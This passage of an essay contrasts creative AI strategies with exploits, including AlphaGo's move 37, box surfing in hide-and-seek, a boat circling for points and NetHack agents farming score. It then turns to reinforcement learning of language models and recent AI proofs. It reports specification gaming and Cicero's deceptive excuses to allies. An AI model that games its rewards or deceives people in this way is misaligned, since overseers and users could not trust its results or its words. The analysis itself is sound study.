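It makes sense to treat locking as a rule of the game, like the rule that seekers must wait while the hiders prepare, rather than as a claim about how boxes behave. The list then consists of the physics that the simulator copies and the rules that the designers set. Those rules still depend on what the designers want, but the designers write them into the program before training begins, so they can't quietly change them after seeing the results.

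Even so, somebody has to say which features of the simulation are copies of the target world and which are rules. A defender of surfing could claim that the agents have jet engines, which would let a person ride a box across a room. This claim fails because Baker and colleagues themselves describe surfing as exploiting an inaccuracy in the design, though nothing in the code contradicts it. The target world therefore determines most of the answer, but the designers still have to say what the target is.

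It also applies only to flaws in the environment. A boat could circle in a real lagoon, and no physical law makes finishing the purpose of a race. To cover flaws in a reward, the list has to include the purpose of the task.

### Why Go is the easy case

AlphaGo trained under the actual rules of Go, which don't stand in for any other task. Winning is both the reward and the goal, so J₁ and J₂ are the same function and always rank policies in the same order. AlphaGo could play a bad move, but any legal win counted, so the debate about move 37 has been about how good the move was.

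Even in a game with fixed rules, an agent can follow the rules and still exploit a reward that differs from the goal. In NetHack, a dungeon game first released in 1987, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and return to the surface. Success is so rare that researchers usually train agents on the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues recount that in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters for points.

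Even in Go, an agent can find an exploit if the programmed rules differ from the ones people play by. The first adversary that beat KataGo won on a scoring technicality, so its wins were legal under the programmed rules but would not have counted in a game between people.

Meta's other Diplomacy program, Cicero, is harder to classify. It negotiates in ordinary language, and its designers trained it not to communicate false plans. Zijlstra noticed that it often stopped sending messages when it was about to betray someone. After a move that an ally wouldn't like, it quite often claimed not to have seen the ally's message in time. Deceit is part of Diplomacy, so this is good play under the rules of the game. But it also looks like a loophole in the designers' restriction, which covered plans but not excuses.

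### The main cases side by side

The next table applies the five tests to the strategies discussed so far. For hide-and-seek, the answers about repair are predictions based on how each strategy works, except the answer for leaving the arena, which the designers addressed by adding a penalty.

| Strategy | Did it serve the designers' purpose? | Does it survive repair? | Would it work in the target world? | Do experts approve? | Does it hold up against new opponents? | Verdict |
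|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move 37 | Yes, as a way to win | Nothing to repair | Yes, Go is the target | Yes, after doubts | Probably | Creative |
| Fort building | Yes, and they expected it | Yes | Yes, if locking is a rule | No experts | Until seekers use ramps | Legitimate |
| Ramp use | Yes, and they expected it | Yes | Yes | No experts | Until hiders remove the ramps | Legitimate |
| Box surfing | Disputed | No | No | No experts | Until hiders lock the boxes | Exploit of the physics |
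| Leaving the arena | No | No | Yes, people can run away too | No experts | Probably | Exploit of a missing rule |
| Trapping the seekers | Partly | Depends on the repair | Yes, if players may push others | No experts | Not tested | Disputed |
| Circling boat | No | No | Yes, but it wouldn't win a race | No | Rivals didn't matter | Exploit of the reward |

No single criterion separates creative strategies from exploits. Ramp use would work in the target world and surfing wouldn't, but the hiders' strategy of running away would also work there. A person can carry a screen out of the playground and keep going, which is why children who play hide-and-seek agree on boundaries. Running away is ruled out by the purpose of the game, because a game in which the hiders have left isn't much of a contest.

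Box surfing can reasonably be defended as creative. The seekers found the hiders, which is what they were rewarded for. They combined a ramp, a box and the grab action in a way that nobody had shown them, and Quanta Magazine called this a more innovative use of tools than the programmers had imagined. All of that can also be true of an exploit, which is defined by what its success depends on and may be just as difficult to discover. Because the project aimed for physically grounded behaviour, box surfing's dependence on a push without a counterforce is enough to classify it as an exploit.

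Trapping the seekers is harder to classify. If the purpose was to protect the food, the hiders did so in a way the designers hadn't thought of, which resembles move 37. But if the food was only there to encourage large forts, it was itself a proxy, and the hiders got the reward without building what the designers wanted, which is specification gaming. The team's reaction supports the first reading. They never report changing the rule that let hiders push players who couldn't move, and they offer the trap as evidence that self-play produces complex behaviour.

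### When an exploit becomes accepted play

People also find strategies that the makers of a game didn't foresee, and the makers then have to decide how to respond. For much of the twentieth century, high jumpers crossed the bar sideways or face down, though the rules required only that they take off from one foot. Dick Fosbury won the 1968 Olympic title by going over backwards, head first, a technique known as the "Fosbury flop". It depended on the thick foam mats that had replaced sand, which was dangerous to land on with one's back or neck. The flop served the purpose of the event, which is to find out who can clear the greatest height, even though an official could have called it a loophole created by the new mats. Most elite jumpers soon adopted it.

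In the 1970s, some long jumpers began turning a full forward somersault in the air, and athletics officials banned the technique as dangerous. In swimming, some backstrokers of the 1980s covered more than half of a 50-metre length under water using a dolphin kick, because this was faster than swimming on the surface. The sport's governing body allowed the kick but limited the underwater distance, first to 10 metres and later to 15.

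Video games provide a closer parallel to surfing. In *Quake* (1996), an exploding rocket pushes nearby players away. Players discovered that they could reach otherwise inaccessible ledges by jumping and firing at their own feet, though they lost some health. Designers of later shooters planned for rocket jumping, and *Team Fortress 2* (2007) made it a standard skill for one of its characters. No real soldier could travel this way, but that doesn't matter because *Quake* isn't practice for any real task.

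The line between a creative strategy and an exploit can move if somebody has the authority to change the target. OpenAI could have released hide-and-seek as a video game and declared box surfing legal, which would have made it a clever and legitimate tactic. A team using the same simulator to prepare a warehouse robot can't do this, because a real robot on top of a box would stay still whatever the team declared.

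The adoption of overbets in poker and early corner invasions in Go was a different sort of change. These moves were always legal, so no rule-maker had to accept them, but players changed their minds about whether they were good.

### Is the difference only in the attitude of the observer?

"Creative" and "exploit" might just be names for surprises that people like and surprises that they don't. This view has strong support. Rocket jumping changed from an oddity to a feature without any change in what the player does. If OpenAI had been looking for bugs in its simulator, box surfing would have been the best result of the project. Krakovna and colleagues' two perspectives also support this view.

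This view is right that a strategy is an exploit only relative to a purpose and a target, which people choose. But once they have chosen, their attitude no longer decides the answer. Whether surfing works without the free push depends on forces, and a team that liked surfing could still find that it doesn't. Whether the boat finished the race is even easier to check. Observers can be wrong about both, so the difference between a creative strategy and an exploit isn't only a matter of how they feel.

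Attitude has the most influence when designers state their purpose only after seeing the result. They could limit that influence by writing down, before training, which parts of the environment imitate the world, which parts are rules and what outcome the reward stands for. If they had noted that the agents' push approximated walking, they would have recognized surfing as an exploit the day it appeared. Writing these things down probably wouldn't have settled the case of the trapped seekers, because the designers would have had to anticipate hiders pushing seekers around.

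## Can the agent itself be called creative?

A strategy can be creative even if nothing creative produced it. Suppose someone picks chess moves by rolling dice and hits on a brilliant sacrifice. The sacrifice is as good as if a grandmaster had played it, but nobody would call the dice creative. Move 37 was a creative strategy because it was a sound way of winning that used no flaw in the game, but that doesn't settle whether AlphaGo itself was creative.

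### Boden's three kinds of creativity

Much of this debate uses the vocabulary of the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas or artefacts that are new, surprising and valuable. According to *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, most definitions require only novelty and usefulness. The paper traces the requirement of surprise to a 1962 statement by the psychologist Jerome Bruner.

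An idea may be new to the person who has it or new in human history. Boden imagines a twelve-year-old who has never read *Macbeth* and compares sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. Shakespeare made the comparison first, but the girl has still been creative. Boden thinks novelty to the creator matters more for understanding how creativity works, because the puzzle is how a person comes up with something she has never thought before.

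Boden distinguishes three kinds of creativity. *Combinational* creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as when a physicist compares an atom to the solar system. *Exploratory* creativity takes place within a *conceptual space*, an established style of thinking with its own rules. A street artist who finds that her usual way of sketching can also catch the hint of a smile has discovered something her style always allowed. *Transformational* creativity changes one of the rules, so that people can think what they couldn't think before. In *Computer Models of Creativity*, Boden (2009) gives the example of the chemist Friedrich von Kekulé. Under the rule that every organic molecule is a string of carbon atoms, benzene couldn't be a ring. Kekulé proposed that it was one, which opened up a new branch of chemistry.

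Fort building in hide-and-seek is exploratory creativity at most. OpenAI's team supplied the boxes, the locks and the time to build, and expected forts, so the forts were new only to the agents. Fort building doesn't fit combinational creativity well, because that draws on a rich store of knowledge and these agents started with random networks.

Move 37 is harder to classify. Halina (2021), in *Insightful artificial intelligence*, credits AlphaGo with transformational creativity, while Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, a long essay published by a machine-learning podcast, call its creativity exploratory. They disagree because they have different spaces in mind. AlphaGo didn't change the rules of Go, so it only explored the space those rules define. Halina means the way professionals think about Go, including their proverbs and standard sequences, and AlphaGo's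 games did change that.

Her case rests on AlphaGo's play as a whole, since one shoulder hit on the fifth line would hardly have changed Go theory. A weakness in her case is that Boden's account requires the creator to change the style, and here human players changed it when they studied the games. AlphaGo made no similar change to its own play during the second game in Seoul. Its search found a good exception to human habits, but its policy network continued to rate such moves as very unlikely. Boden sees no sharp line between exploring and transforming, because even a trivial change of rule allows something that was impossible before, and somebody has to judge whether the change is fundamental.

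### Ravens, crows and AlphaGo

Halina, a philosopher of science at Cambridge, compares AlphaGo with animals that solve problems. Psychologists who study animal minds call it *insight* when a complete solution appears suddenly, without trial and error. In one test, food hangs from a perch on a string too long for a bird to raise in a single pull. The bird has to pull up a length, hold it down with a foot and reach for the next. One raven pecked at the string a few times, then repeated these steps without error until it had the food.

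Researchers look for two abilities behind such a performance. One is mental scenario building, or working through possible actions before trying any of them. The other is knowledge of general properties, such as rigidity or weight, that apply far beyond the problem at hand.

Halina likens AlphaGo's tree search to scenario building. The program can follow a move through many simulated continuations without committing to it. The search formula also gives a bonus to rarely tried moves, which takes the search beyond the policy network's recommendations, so AlphaGo can evaluate a move it has never played in a real game.

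AlphaGo has no comparable general knowledge, however. In Tibetan Go, a player who holds all four corner points gets extra points, and a Korean variant adds a wager for every ten points of the winning margin. People who know Go can usually adapt to such changes, but AlphaGo can't play these variants successfully because its input and training cover only the standard game. Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacks the insight found in animals but is creative in a different way.

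She even suggests that human concepts can make solutions harder to find. *Functional fixedness* is the tendency to see a thing only in its usual role. In a classic experiment, people had to attach a candle to a wall using matches and a box of tacks, and few thought of emptying the box and tacking it up as a shelf. A proverb such as "the second line is the route to defeat" may limit Go players in the same way. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee had some of these biases too, because its priors came from human games, but its search could override them.

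The hide-and-seek agents do worse by Halina's standard because their policy chooses each action directly, without searching through imagined continuations. They also needed about 25 million games to learn to build forts, which is the kind of trial and error that tests of insight are designed to exclude.

### "It only searches"

Mind Matters' *Why AI Appears To Create Things* (2019) argues that AlphaGo's winning move showed no more creative insight than its routine ones. The same formula and averaging did produce them all, but the argument rests on the assumption that a creative idea needs a special process. Boden denies this even for people. She compares creativity to tennis, where one must understand how an ordinary player manages on a municipal court before one can understand how Wimbledon champions play.

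Some psychologists think human creativity is a kind of search. Donald Campbell proposed in 1960 that creative thought works by blind variation and selective retention. On this theory, the mind produces ideas without knowing which will succeed and keeps those that pass some test. Dean Keith Simonton, who developed the theory, argues that an idea is more creative the less its creator knew beforehand about its worth. If they are right, the objection that an agent only searches applies to creative people too.

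The theory is disputed, and Boden suspects that people rarely put ideas together at random. AlphaGo didn't generate its candidate moves blindly either, since a network trained on human games proposed them. So the comparison shows only that searching doesn't rule out creativity, not that AlphaGo's search was enough to make it creative.

A later finding also counts against the objection. KataGo's network gives move 37 a probability of about 25% before any search, so a program can favour the move without looking ahead. This is limited evidence about AlphaGo, because KataGo's network learned to predict the results of KataGo's own searches, and its estimate therefore draws on a great deal of earlier searching. AlphaGo's network rated the move at one in ten thousand, and AlphaGo did have to search to find it.

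The two figures also allow a rough measure of how unexpected the move was to each program. The standard measure of surprise for an event of probability p is

surprise = −log₂ p

which gives 13.3 bits for AlphaGo's policy network and 2 bits for KataGo's. By Simonton's reasoning, the move would be a more creative choice for AlphaGo than for KataGo, although KataGo is the stronger player. The same goes for people. A professional who plays a fifth-line shoulder hit today may simply have learned it from a program.

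### Understanding and judgment

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, quoted by Budd and Scarfe, wrote in 2019 that being creative requires being able to understand and judge what one has created. She concluded that no existing computer was creative.

AlphaGo rejects nearly every move it considers, judging them only by how likely they are to win. It can't judge whether a move is beautiful or whether players should revise their textbooks because of it. Its designers gave it the goal of winning, but human professionals also play to win and didn't invent that goal either.

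The clearest evidence about the agents' understanding is that agents that could already build forts learned to surround a cylinder with boxes no faster than new networks did. If they had understood that boxes can enclose things, they should have had a head start. People sometimes fail to use what they know, as in the candle problem, where they know that a box can support things but don't think to use it that way. But that problem calls for an unusual use of the box, while surrounding the cylinder called for the use the agents had practised. Unless further training failed to bring out what the networks knew, the agents had little general understanding of enclosure.

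Impressive behaviour is weak evidence of understanding, as the case of a crow named Betty shows. In 2002, she bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a small bucket of food out of a tube. One of the researchers thought she might understand how hooks work better than any other animal known. Yet she sometimes bent a tool and then tried to use the wrong end, and biologists later found that her species naturally makes hooked tools. Move 37 calls for the same caution, because a single move can't show how much AlphaGo understood.

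Budd and Scarfe look for a more concrete kind of understanding, namely knowing which lines of play matter in a position and why the alternatives fail. They credit AlphaZero with some of this understanding because it examines far fewer positions than older chess programs. At the highest level, a player also sees why a winning line would fail in a position that looks almost the same. AlphaZero's search visits such positions only if the game could lead to them. KataGo's trouble with rings of slightly different sizes fits this account.

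They also point out a limit of the probes that found human chess concepts in AlphaZero. Suppose no position in the test data has a king in check and four queens standing in a square. A probe for "the king is in check" would then give exactly the same results as a probe for "the king is in check and no four queens stand in a square". The probes therefore can't show that the network has the concept as a chess player understands it.

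### Intention and origin

Mark Runco, who studies creativity, argued in 2023 that making something new and effective isn't enough to count as creative. In his view, a creator must also have intent and be authentic, which means acting from its own beliefs and motives. He calls the output of AI systems "pseudo-creativity" because they don't look for problems worth solving and have no experience of the world to express. Aru (2024) likewise concludes that human and AI products can be similar even though the processes behind them differ.

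AlphaGo didn't choose to play Go and had no interest in the game. The hide-and-seek agents come a little closer to finding their own problems, because each side's new strategy gives the other a problem that no designer wrote. But neither side chooses problems by judging which ones seem worth solving.

Budd and Scarfe answer that different processes can achieve the same thing. A jet doesn't fly the way an albatross does, but nobody calls what it does pseudo-flying. They also doubt that creativity needs intent, citing the engineer Percy Spencer, who invented the microwave oven after a chocolate bar melted in his pocket while he stood near a radar set in 1945. This example supports their point less than it seems to, because although Spencer didn't mean to melt the chocolate, he saw what the accident was good for and went on to build something. AlphaGo did nothing comparable after move 37, and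 people worked out what its moves meant for the game.

Budd and Scarfe ask whether an idea *originates* in a system, rather than whether the system intended it. An idea originates in a system if the way the system works regularly produces ideas of that sort. A monkey that typed *Hamlet* by chance would fail this test because it could never do anything like it again. They judge that move 37 originated in AlphaGo. A single unlucky simulation might have made the program miss this move, but its games contain many other strong moves that professionals didn't expect.

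An older objection is that the programmers deserve all the credit. Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer he designed in the nineteenth century, could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Boden agrees that a computer does only what its program enables it to do, but points out that this can go well beyond what the programmer could do or foresee. Arthur Samuel's checkers program learned to beat him in the 1950s. The painter Harold Cohen said that he was a first-class colourist but that his painting program, AARON, was a world-class one. DeepMind's team couldn't have told AlphaGo to play move 37, because none of them could judge it.

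Some critics accept this but say that a program can never gain a fundamentally new capacity, such as a sense its designers didn't give it. Boden's counterexample is the evolved circuit that picked up radio signals because its circuit board happened to work as an aerial. The result also depended on a soldering iron left plugged in nearby. This example answers the critics only for physical devices. AlphaGo's only input is a description of a Go board, and training could not have given it another.

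### Is the surprise only in the audience?

People may have called AlphaGo creative because of what they believed about themselves. *Do submarines swim* (Carchidi, 2022) argues that people apply poorly examined ideas about human intelligence to machines, which leads them to see human qualities in AlphaGo. Lee's reaction gives this some support, because it shows that what surprised people depended on what they knew. According to Halina, he said AlphaGo had shown that moves people may have thought creative "were actually conventional".

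Explaining why people call AlphaGo creative doesn't show that they are wrong, however. Human creativity also surprises some audiences and not others. Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind and colleagues, whose work Budd and Scarfe discuss, call a system *open-ended* for an observer if it keeps producing things the observer can't predict, but its products become more predictable as the observer studies more of them. They say that AlphaGo meets both conditions for human players, who get better by studying its games. Dice are also unpredictable, but they fail the second condition because studying past rolls doesn't help anyone predict the next one.

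### Hassabis's three levels

Hassabis sets a higher standard. According to Budd and Scarfe, he outlined three levels of creativity at an MIT panel in 2023. As Raymond Uzwyshyn explains them on his website, *interpolation* stays within existing data, *extrapolation* goes beyond familiar patterns but keeps to the rules of the field, and *invention* creates a new framework. Uzwyshyn uses move 37 as his example of extrapolation.

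On the tenth anniversary of the game, Hassabis called move 37 a glimpse of AI's potential, but said that true invention would require a system to invent a game as deep, elegant and worthy of study as Go, not just a new strategy for playing it. In an interview, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), he said that today's systems lack "true creativity" because they can't yet ask the right questions. He proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1910 to see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, and said that the answer for now was "clearly no".

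David Silver, another of AlphaGo's makers, told MIT Technology Review that move 37 was an example of creativity and that learning completely from scratch is "almost the essence of creativity". His view is more generous than Hassabis's but compatible with it, since Silver is talking about finding a solution and Hassabis about finding a new problem.

Hassabis's standard is a reasonable test of invention, but as a test of creativity in general it would exclude almost everyone, including Lee Sedol, who never invented a game to rival Go. Boden says that even Mozart spent most of his time exploring styles rather than transforming them. The 1910 test would be easier to score than the invention of a game, because people might need decades of play to learn how deep a new game was.

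### How much of this is about words?

Discussions of AI involve a lot of negotiation over the meaning of terms like "creativity" and "intuition", as *Stream-of-consciousness thoughts on language and AI* observes. In this dispute, fixing the meaning settles most of the answers:

| What "creative" requires | AlphaGo, for move 37 | Hide-and-seek agents, for forts |
|---|---|---|
| A new and useful result | Yes | Yes, but new only to the agents |
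| A result that surprises people | Yes | No, the designers expected it |
| Working through possible actions first | Yes, by search | No |
| Knowledge that carries over to other tasks | No | Very little |
| Choosing one's own problem | No | No |
| Inventing a new framework | No | No |

Someone who calls AlphaGo creative and someone who denies it may agree on every entry in the AlphaGo column and disagree only about which rows matter. More experiments could change some entries, for example if a Go program adapted to an unfamiliar variant without retraining, but they wouldn't settle which rows matter.

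Part of the dispute is substantive but can't be tested at present. If creativity requires a mind that means something by what it does, then whether an agent is creative depends on what meaning and consciousness are, and on whether people could ever accept a computer as a member of their moral community. Boden thought these questions so unsettled that nobody could yet say whether a computer is "really" creative. She also asked a more modest question, how creative something is and in which way, and this can be answered for AlphaGo, which was highly creative in the exploratory sense in one game. The hide-and-seek agents explored as well, but the arena's designers had already thought of building forts.

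## Do language models trained by reinforcement learning show the same two kinds of surprise?

A language model is a neural network that writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It is therefore a policy in the same sense as AlphaGo's network, with the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Developers first train it to predict human writing, which produces a *base model*, and many then train it further with reinforcement learning.

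AlphaGo was trained in the same order, first on human games and then on results. Chris Maddison, one of its developers, says in VietNamNet's *10 năm AlphaGo* (2026) that language models differ from AlphaGo in some respects but use the same core technology.

### A correct answer in place of a win

The closest counterpart to winning at Go is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model receives a mathematics or programming problem and writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program checks the answer. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual reward as 1 if the final answer is exactly right and 0 otherwise. As in Go, the reward defines success but leaves the method open.

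The most common training algorithm, according to *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is group relative policy optimization. The model answers the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with those of the whole group:

credit for an answer = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets a credit of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, less than 1% of its groups of eight would include a correct answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that checkable rewards are generally less noisy than human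 ratings, but that successes may be rare.

Training on human text makes this problem much easier, because a base model can already solve many tasks some of the time. But the text also influences which ideas the model tries, just as human games influenced AlphaGo's priors.

Most of this training has no opponent, so the developers have to make the problems harder as the model improves. The feedback is also cruder than AlphaGo Zero's. In *Eric Jang*, an interview about rebuilding AlphaGo, the podcaster Dwarkesh notes that AlphaGo's search suggests a better action at every move. A simple policy-gradient method for language models has to identify which of more than 100,000 tokens led to the right answer. A correct answer reinforces everything the model wrote before it, including detours and errors that it later fixed.

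The checkers are imperfect too. The rules of Go settle who has won, but a programming test covers only some of the inputs a program might receive, so a program can pass without doing what the user wanted. A mathematical answer can be right even when the reasoning is wrong. For tasks that no program can check, developers often use a second neural network trained on human preferences. *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that such a network is only an approximation, which makes it easier to exploit, and recommends checkable tasks wherever possible.

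### New strategies, or old ones made likelier?

DeepSeek-R1, a model released in 2025, became known for an "aha moment" in training, when it began to stop and reconsider its reasoning. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* describes this as spontaneous self-reflection. If reinforcement learning produced the habit, its emergence would resemble the hiders' discovery of forts. But the base model might already have learned it from text in which people reconsidered their reasoning.

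Yue and colleagues tested the more general question of whether trained models can solve problems that their base models can't. Their measure, *pass@k*, counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts passes the check. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

In a hypothetical example, a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second.

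| Attempts (k) | Base model, first problem | Base model, second problem | Base model, average | Trained model, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% | 45% |
| 10 | 65% | 18% | 42% | 50% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 87% | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems given enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and image-based problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems at 128 attempts than its trained version. In another experiment, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during training, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts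 steadily fell.

Lucky guesses could inflate the base models' scores, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in one set. The base model solved 25 of these questions and produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. Some of its correct answers to hard competition problems also showed the reflective style that people associate with the "aha moment".

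Yue and colleagues conclude that current training makes existing reasoning more likely without adding fundamentally new reasoning. Part of their evidence is that base models gave high probability to the trained models' answers, but that test used only two problems. Their pass@k comparison is much broader, though it covers fairly small models from 2025, and they leave open whether much more training would change the result.

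Their standard for novelty is also very demanding. AlphaGo's human-trained network gave move 37 a probability of one in ten thousand, so 10,000 samples from that network would have had about a 63% chance of including the move. By a pass@k test with a large enough k, the network could already produce it. Yet the network alone would almost never have played the move, and drawing 10,000 samples wouldn't have identified which one was good. Raising a good idea from a probability of one in ten thousand to the preferred choice can itself be a discovery.

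Small improvements can also add up to something that looks new. Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time. It then gets all ten right about once in 170,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90%, the whole solution succeeds 35% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses a similar argument, with theory and experiments, to support the view that reinforcement learning can create new abilities. Training makes the model better at sub-tasks it can already solve, which lets it build longer chains of reasoning that the base model did not produce. People who call this sharpening may agree with people who call it a new skill about how the probabilities changed.

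The best-known experimental reply is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on a varied set of 136,000 problems. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where its starting model had failed at every attempt. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. On some mathematics benchmarks, however, the trained model covered no more problems than the starting model, or fewer, much as Yue and colleagues had found. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also claims to extend reasoning beyond the base model's abilities, by using a training curriculum.

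These results are reasonably consistent. Training on familiar kinds of problems mostly makes the model more reliable, while longer training on tasks it initially did poorly on can lead it to new solutions. A starting model that failed every attempt may still have been able to solve the task, since a solution that comes up once in a million attempts would almost certainly not appear in a few hundred.

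Yue and colleagues found that training a model on the written reasoning of a stronger model is a more dependable way to extend its range. A model trained this way beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Go professionals learned from AlphaGo in much the same way.

### Language models that play themselves

Self-play might supply the changing challenges that a fixed set of problems lacks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues, several of whom also worked with Yue, had one language model both invent programming tasks and solve them. In each task, the model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fit a set of examples. The computer checked the answer by running the code.

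The reward for inventing a task depends on s, the share of attempts in which the model solves it:

reward for the task = 1 − s, if s is above 0 and below 1; otherwise 0

A task that the model solves a quarter of the time earns a reward of 0.75, while one that it always or never solves earns nothing. This pushes the tasks towards the limit of what the model can do, as an evenly matched opponent would. The resulting model scored higher overall on tests of programming and mathematics than comparable models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had collected. The model had already learned from human text, so the "zero" in the title refers only to the data for reinforcement learning.

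*SPIRAL* (2025), by Liu and colleagues, trains language models by having them play copies of themselves at simple games such as tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a form of poker with a three-card deck. After training on Kuhn poker alone, one model improved by 8.6% on mathematics tests and 8.4% on tests of general reasoning.

The improvement in mathematics is surprising compared with hide-and-seek, where fort building didn't help agents even with a similar building task. Three-card poker can't teach algebra, so the game more likely strengthened habits such as working through cases, which the model could apply to mathematics it had already read about. Neither project has produced anything as striking as AlphaGo's opening play or the hiders' trap. They show that self-play can improve a language model, which is a weaker result than finding strategies that people didn't know.

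### Discoveries that a checker can confirm

The clearest early case of a sound surprise came from AlphaEvolve, a search system that DeepMind presented in 2025. It keeps a collection of programs and uses Gemini, Google's language model, to change them. It runs and scores each new version and keeps the better ones for further changes. Gemini's parameters stay fixed throughout, so AlphaEvolve resembles the evolutionary algorithms that produced Sims's swimming creatures, with Gemini's changes in place of random mutation.

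AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices, or tables, of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best earlier method for this case applied Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm twice and needed 49. The saving grows for larger matrices because the method also works on tables made of smaller tables. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, applying it at five levels reduces the number of multiplications by about 10%. Anyone can check the algebra, so the strategy can't depend on a flaw in the scoring.

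Hassabis calls this AlphaEvolve's "own Move 37 moment" and compares its exploration of code to AlphaGo's search for moves. The computer scientist Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, doubts that AlphaEvolve inherited its ideas from AlphaGo. Both systems use a network that learned from people to guide their search, but AlphaEvolve has no self-play or value network, and it doesn't retrain its language model on its successes. AlphaEvolve is therefore good evidence that language models can help find unforeseen solutions, but weak evidence about what reinforcement learning adds.

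Mathematics has since produced larger surprises. Many rely on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. This check gives mathematics a result almost as definite as a win or loss in Go. The model AlphaProof, which Hassabis describes as the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's design, combined a language model with AlphaZero's search and reinforcement learning to prove formal statements. Together with a geometry program, it reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

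Even here, the score and the goal can differ. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* explains that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. If someone translated the problem into code incorrectly, a flawless proof may answer a different, easier question, which would be an exploit or at least an accident with the same effect.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematics library confirmed the next day that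 all 175,187 files compiled, that the statement matched the original hypothesis and that the proof used no extra assumptions. Several independent checking programs gave the same result, and Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, repeated the checks and confirmed it.

These checks test for ways a formal proof could be an exploit, such as a wrong statement, a hidden assumption or a fault in one checking program. They make it very likely that the proof is sound. Wider acceptance will take longer. *Did AI just solve a century-old math problem?* (Brumfiel, 2026) reported on 28 November that mathematicians were still trying to answer that question. The Clay Mathematics Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians before it awards its million-dollar prize for a solution.

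It is harder to say whether this counts as the model's discovery. Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks. He chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then supplied key steps and "far outpaced" him. He admits he doesn't yet understand all of the argument. Like AlphaGo's developers with move 37, he can't fully judge the result himself, although in his case a program can check it.

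OpenAI's results vary more in how well people have checked them. In October 2026 the company published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Some of the papers have already been retracted because of mistakes, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims AI-Solved Riemann Hypothesis*, on the news aggregator HeadTopics. It doesn't give a number, so the share that will avoid retraction is unknown.

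Later that month OpenAI announced a proof of the first half of the Yang–Mills problem, which is to show that the equations behind much of particle physics make sense without approximations. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists whom OpenAI had brought together accepted the result on 10 November after checking that the Lean code matched the problem. OpenAI had not yet shared the 1,147-page written proof, which the physicists didn't claim to understand fully.

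That proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, thinks that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. On that view, the achievement was mostly to carry out an existing plan that was enormous and difficult.

The Riemann proof may be a much better parallel to move 37 than the Yang–Mills proof is. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many things "that people had toyed with", which fits Boden's combinational creativity. On a first look, he thinks the full proof contains something completely different, but closer study would have to confirm this.

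None of these accounts separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of human text, larger models and longer searches. They also give little information about how often the models fail, which is easier to measure on a fixed set of problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI systems, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved two of 68 problems (about 3%) in the official run of its FrontierMath Erdős set, named after the mathematician Paul Erdős. The run came before the results of October and November, so newer models may do better, but reported successes can still come from a much larger number of attempts.

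### Winning by changing the test

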